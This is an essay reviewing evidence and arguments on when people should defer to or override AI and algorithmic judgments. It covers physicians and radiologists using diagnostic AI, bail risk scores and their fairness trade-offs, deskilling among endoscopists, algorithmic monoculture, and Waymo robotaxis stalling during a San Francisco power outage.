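Few experiments record how individual disagreements end. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) does record them, comparing 736 unaided answers by physicians with the answers they gave to the same questions after seeing a language model's advice. Physicians accepted the correction 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and the model was right, and they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and the model was wrong.

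These two figures are almost the same, so the physicians ended up right in about 64% of such disagreements, regardless of how often the model was right. They would have done better by always following the model if it was right in more than about 64% of the disagreements, and by always ignoring it if it was right in fewer than about 36%. Between those limits, they did better by judging when to trust it than they would have by following either rule. The limits are approximate because the second figure could plausibly be from 51% to 78%.

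The physicians trusted the model's advice more when it came with a supporting citation, but they were no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. With a citation, they accepted 77% of correct advice, up from 34%, but resisted only 35% of wrong advice, down from 92%.

The best-known trial of a chatbot in diagnosis provides less direct evidence. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that access to GPT-4 hardly improved doctors' scores, although GPT-4 alone did much better. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients. Graders awarded points for the final diagnosis, but also for listing plausible alternatives, giving the evidence for and against each, and proposing next steps.

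Some of the doctors may never have seen GPT-4's better answers, so the trial doesn't show that they rejected them. The researchers had refined their own prompt before running GPT-4 alone, whereas the doctors had to write theirs, and 5 of the 25 who could use GPT-4 had never tried a chatbot. Sánchez also points out that the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit from giving doctors GPT-4. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a similar trial with 92 physicians, in which those with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients than those without it.

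In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of prompts by showing radiologists the AI's predictions on screen. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without these predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers had no certain diagnoses, so they measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

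Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The estimates became more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI didn't.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own. Both predictions came from the same X-ray, so a misleading shadow could fool both, and agreement between them was weaker evidence than it seemed. An ideal combination of the two opinions would have beaten 86% of the radiologists. Since the radiologists didn't combine them well, the researchers think most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI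 alone.

That advice seems to conflict with the Swedish screening trial, where radiologists using AI found more cancers. The results may differ because the Swedish software also decided which scans needed a second radiologist, so it helped even if no radiologist weighed its score correctly. The chest X-ray AI was also an older system, first described in 2019.

### The pattern across many experiments

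*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published from 2020 to 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

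The effect of combining people with AI depended on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. The argument for a duty to follow AI concerns only the second situation, where overrides did the most damage.

In one of these experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people using the AI. If the people using the AI overrode it on a fifth of the reviews, 40% of their overrides were right, given that they scored 4 points lower than the AI alone. Random overrides would have been right 27% of the time, so these people would have had some sense of when the AI was wrong, but not enough to improve on its accuracy. In the same experiment, people were better than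 the AI at classifying birds, with 81% accuracy compared with 73%, and people using the AI reached 90%.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers test the AI by itself. AI agents searched for and read the papers, with small checks by the researchers, so the data probably contain some mistakes. However, the result closely matches the earlier one, which people compiled by hand from almost entirely different studies.

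Both meta-analyses include many participants who were not doctors, and the results varied widely between experiments. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students using a language model diagnosed more accurately than the students or the model did alone. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model, and the cardiologists who used it usually caught them. Some of these errors resembled Meehl's broken leg. If the model describes a finding that isn't in the scan report, a doctor who checks the report can be nearly certain that the model is wrong.

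### Why written cases are not clinics

In 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator had correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 20% for 21 experienced physicians. If the gap in accuracy were that large in a clinic, a doctor who overrode the AI would usually be making a mistake.

However, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy point out in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians could not use textbooks or ask colleagues, as they would at work. The journal also selects cases because they are difficult and atypical. A family doctor who rarely sees such cases may do badly on them and still be very good at treating her own patients. Microsoft's study had also not been peer reviewed when *AI vs doctors* was written.

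In a written case, someone else has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to record. Goh and colleagues warn that their cases, which clinicians had summarized, didn't test these skills, and that their results don't justify letting a language model diagnose patients without a doctor. If a real patient forgets to mention a drug or describes a symptom misleadingly, the record will be wrong, and even an AI that reasons perfectly from it may misdiagnose the patient.

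Rare diseases are also far more common in written cases than among real patients. Suppose an AI recognizes 85% of patients with some rare disease and wrongly suggests it for 2% of everyone else. In a test where every patient has the disease, the AI is right whenever it suggests it. But if 1 in 1,000 clinic patients has the disease, then among 100,000 patients the AI would correctly suggest it for 85 of the 100 who have it and wrongly for 1,998 others, so only about 4% of its suggestions would be right. A doctor would have good reason to be sceptical of them, although she should still order a cheap, harmless test if missing the disease would be bad enough.

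### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing the AI's answer

If the AI is reliably better at reading scans, the track-record argument implies that the doctor's own reading should no longer count. Lange thinks the doctor should weigh both readings, and warns that a doctor who doesn't might assume the AI's reading already reflects everything she knows. A human expert may hesitate or explain poorly when a case is beyond his competence, but an AI often gives no such sign.

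Having the AI report its uncertainty only partly solves the problem. The X-ray system in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave probabilities, but radiologists did worse when they saw its uncertain predictions.

That experiment supports Lange in theory, because an ideal combination of the radiologist's opinion and the AI's was more accurate than the AI alone. But the radiologists didn't achieve that combination, and a hospital's rules have to suit how its doctors actually use the AI. If doctors weigh the AI's answers badly, they could save more lives by accepting those answers.

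Lange can accept much of this, since deferring is also his default. He makes an exception for evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. This covers the broken leg, but probably not a doctor who looks at the same image as the AI and interprets it differently. She would need a further reason not to defer, such as a known bias in the system or a patient unlike those it was tested on.

If the AI is a language model, she can also tell it the missing fact and ask again, which Lange suggests as one way to bring a user's own reasons back in. If she mentions the old scar and the model still flags a possible tumour, she can no longer object that it lacked that information, though it might still give the scar too little weight.

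A hospital could require doctors to record a specific reason for each override, and later check who was right. This would show how often its own doctors' overrides are correct. It could then let a doctor keep overriding the AI on a particular kind of scan only if that doctor's overrides had usually been right. The hospital would need to follow up patients after doctors dismissed the AI's alarms, or it would not discover which dismissals were mistaken.

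### Deferring or asking a second doctor

Grote and Berens discussed a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a patient has skin cancer, when both are about equally confident. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Grote and Berens thought it hard to say how much weight the AI deserves without knowing how it reached its answer. Still, they thought it reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, since the algorithm had probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

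Kempt and Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" that requires a doctor to get a second opinion from another physician when an AI contradicts the doctor's diagnosis. They argued that two physicians can explain their reasoning to each other and share responsibility for the decision, while a physician and an AI cannot.

When there are only two possible answers, this rule in effect gives the second physician the deciding vote. The rule leads to better diagnoses than deferring to the AI only if she is right more often than the AI in the disputed cases. That is far from certain, because she was trained similarly to the first physician and may make the same mistakes. But the rule would add fairly little work. If the doctor and the AI disagreed about 10% of scans, only those would need a second reading.

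Pozzi and colleagues object that there may be no time for a second opinion, and that the second physician may suggest a third answer. They add that the rule treats agreement as safe, even though both the doctor and the AI can be wrong. An AI that repeats a doctor's mistake may make her more confident in it. The radiologists who treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own would be especially vulnerable to this.

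Pozzi and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor him without treatment. The doctor has seen that he is stable and heard that he fears bleeding because of earlier experiences. The AI has compared him with many similar patients. After considering the AI's advice, the doctor might choose a shorter course of the drug. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that disagreement can be useful because it prompts a doctor to look again, and that no single rule should settle every case.

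This is persuasive for treatment, where there may be no agreed way to score the answers and a compromise can make sense. It is less persuasive for the CT scan, because a tumour is either there or not. The imaginary AI performs only about as well as human clinicians, so the example doesn't test whether they should follow a better one. Deciding case by case is roughly what people did in most of the override experiments, and when the AI was better, their overrides usually made the decisions less accurate than the AI's own.

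### What patients owe their doctors

A patient who can't read a scan has good reason to believe a radiologist who can. It would be odd for her to average the radiologist's opinion with her own guess. If an AI had an equally large advantage over the radiologist, the radiologist would seem to have the same reason to believe the AI.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, explains that a decision about treatment depends on what matters to the patient as well as on what is likely to happen. He imagines a patient, Hannah, who might reject a treatment because of her religion or because it would stop her doing something she cares about. Even accurate predictions can't by themselves determine what Hannah should do. An AI that ranked treatments by survival could get every probability right and still recommend one she has good reason to refuse.

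If Hannah entered her priorities into the system, its recommendation could be much better, but even a perfect prediction of what she would choose is not her consent. She may also change her mind when she hears the options.

The comparison therefore gives doctors a reason to believe a better-performing AI, but it doesn't give the AI authority over treatment or give doctors a general right to override it. Hannah may refuse surgery because it is her body and her life, but a doctor who merely doubts the AI's diagnosis has no such claim. A doctor who departs from the AI's recommendation because Hannah wants something else is respecting Hannah's choice. But ignoring a cancer warning because she trusts her own judgment more would put Hannah's life at risk, possibly without Hannah's knowledge.

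Informed consent is meant to prevent this kind of hidden risk. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about a treatment's material risks and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. Many patients would think it significant that a well-tested system had found a possible tumour, even if their doctor disagreed. Holm cites a similar view, that patients may be poorly placed to consent if they don't know how certain a diagnosis is.

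The doctor with the CT scan could tell her patient that the software marked an abnormality, that she thinks it is a false alarm, and how often such alarms are real. She could then offer another scan. If 4% of the alarms are real, some patients will want the scan and others won't, and each can choose without the doctor or the AI deciding for them. Staff in a screening programme that produces thousands of false alarms a year can't easily have this conversation about each one, so they would have to decide in advance which alarms to tell patients about.

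## Bail decisions, where algorithms predict better than judges

A defendant awaiting trial has no say in whether he goes to jail, unlike a patient, who can hear about a disputed alarm and decide for herself what to do. A judge decides for him, often within minutes of first seeing him. *A Multi-disciplinary and Comparative Approach to Evaluating Pre-trial Detention Decisions* (Dhami and van den Brink, 2022) calls this one of the most controversial decisions in criminal justice, because it takes away people's liberty while the law still presumes them innocent.

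In New York City, a judge can release a defendant, order him jailed, or set cash bail, which he can pay to go free until trial. A defendant who can't raise the money goes to jail, as HRDAG's *How Causal Analysis Confirmed Impact of Cash Bail on Verdicts* (2025) explains. In many places, the judge is supposed to predict whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released. Meehl found that formulas usually match or beat people at this kind of prediction from a person's record.

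### Comparing an algorithm with judges

The best-known test is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used records of 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict it from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

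Testing the algorithm was difficult because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released. The defendant may also be riskier than his record suggests, if the judge jailed him because of something the record leaves out.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing judges who see similar mixes of cases but release different shares of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and 135 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants and 112 miss court. The algorithm then picks the 100 riskiest people among the lenient judge's 900. If 50 of those 100 missed court, jailing all 100 would have left 800 people released, 85 of whom missed court, compared with the strict judge's 112. Every outcome in this comparison is known, because the algorithm selects only from people whom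 a judge released.

Measured this way, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges did. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

The researchers then simulated letting the algorithm make every decision. It would have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the researchers had to assume that people whom judges had jailed would, if released, have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

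The researchers also trained a second algorithm to predict what judges would decide. Following its predictions would have worked better than following the judges' actual decisions, which suggests that some details, perhaps a defendant's manner in court, mislead judges.

In the paper, "crime" is shorthand for missing a court date, which often isn't the serious harm that premise 2 requires. The simulated algorithm also reduced violent crime, but the clearest serious harm it could prevent is jail. At the rates in the data, jailing 41.9% fewer people would have kept about 84,000 defendants out of jail over the five years.

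### What happened when judges received scores

Courts that adopted risk scores left the decision with the judge. Kentucky made scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of the increase had disappeared by early 2016. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the change, told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". She found that the share of defendants who actually got out of jail rose only slightly, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

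Virginia gave judges risk scores for a different decision, how to sentence people convicted of felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but that neither public safety nor incarceration rates detectably improved. In an earlier version, they reported that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones, although judges seemed to use the scores less over time. *Judging Risk*, also on Virginia, found that judges varied widely in how they used the scores and disagreed about whether they should.

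A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives better evidence about bail. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a score called the Public Safety Assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that showing judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a further analysis of the experiment, found that following the score automatically would have classified defendants less accurately than the judges' decisions did.

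That result doesn't contradict the New York simulation, because the two algorithms are very different. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine facts about a defendant, while Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm learned complicated patterns from hundreds of thousands of cases. More variables don't guarantee a better tool. *Psychological AI* notes that COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 variables, predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. A court therefore can't use the New York result to justify using a different tool.

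New York City spent five years and $2.7 million on its own tool for about 200 judges to use. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* reports that early data suggested the tool's recommendations matched defendants' likelihood of returning to court. This is evidence that the predictions were accurate, but not that judges made better decisions with them.

### Whether the scores should bind judges

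A judge who overrides a risk score may have a different aim from the one the algorithm was built for, whereas a doctor who overrides a scan-reading AI is trying to do what the AI was built to do. So the fact that overrides in medicine often made decisions worse doesn't by itself show that judges are to blame for these disappointing results, or that courts should make the scores binding, as someone who believes the simulation might argue.

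The earlier version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that Virginia's judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are less mature and may change. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may know that the defendant is likely to reoffend. Making the risk scores binding would have prevented that leniency without correcting any mistake about risk.

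Researchers have trouble telling whether a judge misjudged risk or chose to be lenient, because they can't see what the judge was trying to achieve. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) uses the term "systematic prediction mistake" for decisions that result from misjudging a group's risk rather than from the judge's preferences about who should face bail. Using the New York data, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make such mistakes (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*). The true share could be higher, but many of the other judges might have been predicting accurately and pursuing different aims. Rambachan stresses that whether an algorithm would do better depends on the goals of the justice system.

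Judges also have personal reasons to be harsh. If a judge releases a man who then kills someone, newspapers may print the judge's name, but nobody finds out when a man kept in jail would have been harmless. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges could expect less blame if something went wrong. A recommendation can therefore change decisions even if it gives the judge no new information about the defendant.

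The judges didn't follow these recommendations evenly. In another version of the paper, Albright reports that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. This is a stronger argument for binding rules than a score's average accuracy, because defendants whom the law regards as equally risky should not be treated differently because of their race.

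A legislature could write mercy into a binding rule, for example by permitting detention above a 40% risk for adults but only above 60% for defendants under 21. Voters could see how much weight the law gives to youth, which they can't do when each judge decides privately. Judges would still need a narrow power to depart from the rule for facts that the score omits, such as a credible threat against a witness. However, the case for binding scores depends on the evidence for the particular tool, and the Wisconsin trial suggests that at least one widely used tool isn't good enough.

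### Why a score can't be fair in every sense

Even a legislature that wanted to follow the best predictor would have to decide what makes a predictor fair. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. The overall error rate was similar for Black and white defendants, but among those who were not later rearrested, 45% of Black defendants had received a high-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) explains that such a score could expose a harmless person to high bail, detention or a longer sentence. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk of rearrest for both groups.

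Both claims can be true. In this invented example, 40% of one group would miss court if released, and 30% of the other:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would miss court | 400 | 300 |
| Rated high-risk | 500 | 250 |
| Rated high-risk who would miss court | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Rated low-risk who would miss court | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| Would return, but rated high-risk | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
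| Would miss court, but rated low-risk | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

In both groups, a high rating means a 60% risk of not returning to court, and a low rating means a 20% risk. Yet among people who would have returned, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get a high rating as those in group B.

No adjustment to the algorithm can remove this conflict unless its predictions become perfect. Let b be the share of a group who would miss court, v the share of its high-rated members who would do so, and m the share of those who would miss court but get a low rating. The share of people who would return but get a high rating is then

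[b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m).

If v is the same in both groups but b differs, the two kinds of error can't both be equal across the groups. The formula gives 33% for group A and 14% for group B.

A court could equalize the error rates instead. Suppose that in each group, the tool wrongly gave a high rating to 20% of the people who would return and a low rating to 30% of those who wouldn't. In group A, 280 of the 400 people rated high-risk would miss court, or 70%. In group B, it would be 210 of 350, or 60%. The high-risk label would then mean a higher risk in group A than in group B, and a judge who treated everyone with that label alike would be ignoring a known difference in risk.

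More data can't show which of these standards of fairness a court should prefer. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is the worst wrong will want harmless people in both groups to face the same chance of being jailed. Someone who thinks people who pose the same risk should be treated the same will want a given rating to indicate the same risk in both groups. The choice also depends on what the tool predicts. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, so a score that accurately predicts rearrest will partly reflect where police patrol.

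These problems don't justify leaving matters as they are, because judges treat the groups unequally too. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) compared white and Black defendants in New York City who had the same potential for misconduct. It attributed two-thirds of the difference in release rates to unequal treatment of such defendants and the rest to differences in risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) later showed that ordinary algorithms can discriminate in the same sense when the information they use differs between white and Black people who pose the same risk, but that designers can measure and remove this discrimination. Doing the same for 200 judges would be much harder. Removing the discrimination from an algorithm still means choosing equal error rates over scores that mean the same for both groups, and someone has to defend that choice.

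### Whether a defendant is owed a human decision

Some philosophers think that an accurate and fair algorithm would still wrong the defendant. Susienka argues that judges owe defendants what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply for being a person. This respect requires someone who knows the stakes to endorse the decision and bear what she calls its moral weight. Software can't do that, and a judge who only reads out its answer doesn't. In her view, the wrong would remain even if the software always reached the same conclusion as a good judge.

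A human override doesn't satisfy her, because she expects that judges would seldom use it. She also quotes a warning that people who supervise such systems may become "moral crumple zones" that absorb the blame for decisions they barely control. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia, though, ignored scores quite freely. Her worry might still prove right where the score was more accurate or judges risked punishment for departing from it.

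Susienka also objects that a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case, not a report about people who resemble him. This objection seems to apply to detaining people for what they might do, whoever makes the prediction. A judge who jails a man because he has missed court twice before is also generalizing from other people with such records, so replacing the algorithm with a judge would not resolve the objection.

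In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy, the chance to take part, and the need for individual reasons. Susienka lists him among the right's advocates, but Huq concluded that none of these grounds supports a general right. He thought a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, enforceable in court, would usually protect people better. A defendant who wants to challenge a biased score would probably benefit more from that right than from an equally biased judge.

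Susienka also describes a better hearing than many defendants get. Stevenson writes that in many parts of the United States, people lose their freedom after a one-minute hearing. It is hard to see how a judge could appreciate what is at stake in a stranger's life in that time. Stevenson's remedy is a proper hearing, with evidence and a defence lawyer, which would meet much of Susienka's concern whether or not the judge also saw an algorithm's score.

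Needless detention also fails to respect people. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami whose release depended on which judge they were assigned. Release reduced the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer people pleaded guilty. A person in jail may plead guilty just to go home. If an accurate algorithm would have released him, he could reasonably complain that the court jailed him needlessly so that a human could make the decision.

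Susienka allows for this complaint. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that a defendant from a group courts have treated unfairly might prefer it. She wants the public to decide where the right applies.

Courts could give up little of what either side values by automatically releasing defendants with low risk scores but jailing nobody without a full hearing before a judge. Defendants released this way would lose very little by not seeing a judge, and judges could spend the time saved on people who might be jailed. But victims have claims too. If a man released automatically then attacked his former partner, she could say that no human had considered the danger to her. A court could reduce that risk by excluding charges of violence from automatic release, although some harmless people would then wait in jail for their hearings.

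## Reasons to keep human decisions where machines now do better

Susienka's objection to automated bail decisions would still apply even if the software always decided as a good judge would. Other defenders of human decisions care only about results. They can accept that handing a decision to an AI would save lives this year and still argue that people should keep making that decision, because the handover would do more harm in the long run.

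### Judging a lasting rule instead of a single decision

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill treats utility as the final test of every ethical question, but he means people's permanent interests, not only their present comfort. He argues in chapter 3 that people develop judgment only by making choices, much as they develop muscles only by using them. Someone who lets others plan his life might stay out of harm's way, but he would need no mental power beyond imitation. Mill imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and try court cases, and he thinks "it would be a considerable loss" to exchange even the people of his own day for them.

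Mill was writing mainly about people's choices in their own lives. A radiologist reads scans for other people, who may die from her mistakes, so her development can't count for nearly as much. To defend her right to decide, a consequentialist has to show that patients will be better off in the long run if she keeps it.

Later philosophers explained how a rule could be worth keeping even when a single exception seems to do more good. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare imagines an "archangel" who knows everything relevant and can always work out the best act. Ordinary people lack the time to do this and tend to favour themselves, so they usually do better by following simple principles that have good results overall. Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, goes further in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) and counts an act as wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have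 the best expected results.

Deskilling can happen gradually. A radiologist doesn't lose her skill by letting the AI read one scan, so each time she seems to have no reason to refuse. But if she reasons like this for ten years, she may no longer be able to read a scan alone.

J. J. C. Smart objected in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) that keeping a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good is "superstitious rule-worship". Suppose a hospital gives radiologists the last word, and a radiologist rejects an AI's finding that a woman has a tumour, though everybody else can see that the AI is right. It would be monstrous to send her home untreated out of respect for the rule. Hare could answer that people are bad at recognizing exceptions, but that answer is weaker when a trial has measured how much better the AI does. Hooker's ideal code includes a rule to prevent disasters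 even if that means breaking other rules, which would cover the worst cases but perhaps not every missed tumour.

A third answer is to count the long-term harm in each decision. In the invented screening programme, the AI prevented 40 deaths per 100,000 scans, or one for every 2,500. Suppose that letting it read a million scans would weaken radiologists' skills enough that 500 people could be expected to die in some later failure. Each scan's share of that harm is 1/2,000 of a death, which is more than the 1/2,500 it prevents. Smart could therefore oppose the handover without worshipping any rule, so the philosophical dispute matters less than whether such harms are real.

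Hare's theory doesn't necessarily favour leaving decisions to people either. A very accurate AI is closer to his archangel than any doctor is, and one simple principle for doctors might be to follow the AI.

### What happened to Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of four Polish centres that began using an AI late in 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the researchers could see how doctors who used it on some days performed without it on others.

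| Examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma detected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) within about three months. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI, so something other than AI may have contributed to the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Much of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2%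 to 22.4%, which could be chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

The last row of the table is another reason for doubt, because doctors using the AI found fewer adenomas than they had before it arrived. If they had only become worse at working alone, the AI should have made up for it. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier. Or the AI may have made doctors less attentive even when it was on, in which case trials that compare AI days with non-AI days exaggerate its benefit. In Poland, the detection rate with the AI was about 3 points higher than on non-AI days, but about 3 points lower than in the months before the AI arrived.

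A Norwegian trial had a more reassuring result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of an AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A modest decline is still possible, though probably not one as large as in Poland. The AI hadn't improved these doctors' results either, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, also describes the study's results as reassuring, but doctors can improve over three years through experience alone.

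The Polish and Norwegian findings may both be right. In Poland, doctors were still using the AI on other days, while in Norway they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. If so, doctors would perform worst just after the AI suddenly broke down and would then recover.

Weaker skills matter only when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before they had an AI, and now find them in 34% with it and 22% without it. Overall, they still find adenomas in more patients than before as long as the AI works more than half the time. A clinic could also postpone most colonoscopies until the AI was working again. Deskilling is a much stronger reason to keep human decisions where the work can't wait, or where nobody would notice that the machine had gone wrong.

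### When many decisions fail together

Different doctors make somewhat different mistakes, but an AI they all use may make the same mistake everywhere. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of the people it replaces and never breaks down.

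Their model is about hiring. In a simplified version, two firms each hire one person from a pool that includes one outstanding applicant, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm's recruiters recognize her half the time, independently of the other firm's. An algorithm that both firms can use recognizes her 70% of the time, but when it misses her, it misses her for both. Each firm's chance of hiring her is then:

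| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Suppose two firms are considering the same strong applicant. A hiring algorithm would pick her 70% of the time, and each firm's recruiters, judging independently, would pick her 50% of the time. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both will adopt it, and she will be hired 70% of the time. If both had kept their recruiters, she would have been hired 75% of the time, because the second firm could pick her when the first had missed her. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its recruiters, which gives her an 85% chance, but neither firm would volunteer to keep its recruiters.

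The result depends on the applicant having a second chance. If only one hospital reads a woman's scan, she gains nothing from the fact that another hospital would have made a different mistake. At the same error rate, hospitals miss the same number of cancers on average whether or not they share a system. Correlation does more damage when simultaneous failures overwhelm whoever has to deal with them, as happened in San Francisco.

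On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind and some cars waited in the road.

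During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to company data cited by city officials (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)). A video shown at the city's hearing showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that, in at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)).

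It is sensible for a self-driving car to request human help when its software is uncertain, but this approach fails when hundreds of cars face the same uncertainty at once and share a small staff. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the problem an "operational management failure". Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent, according to a post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

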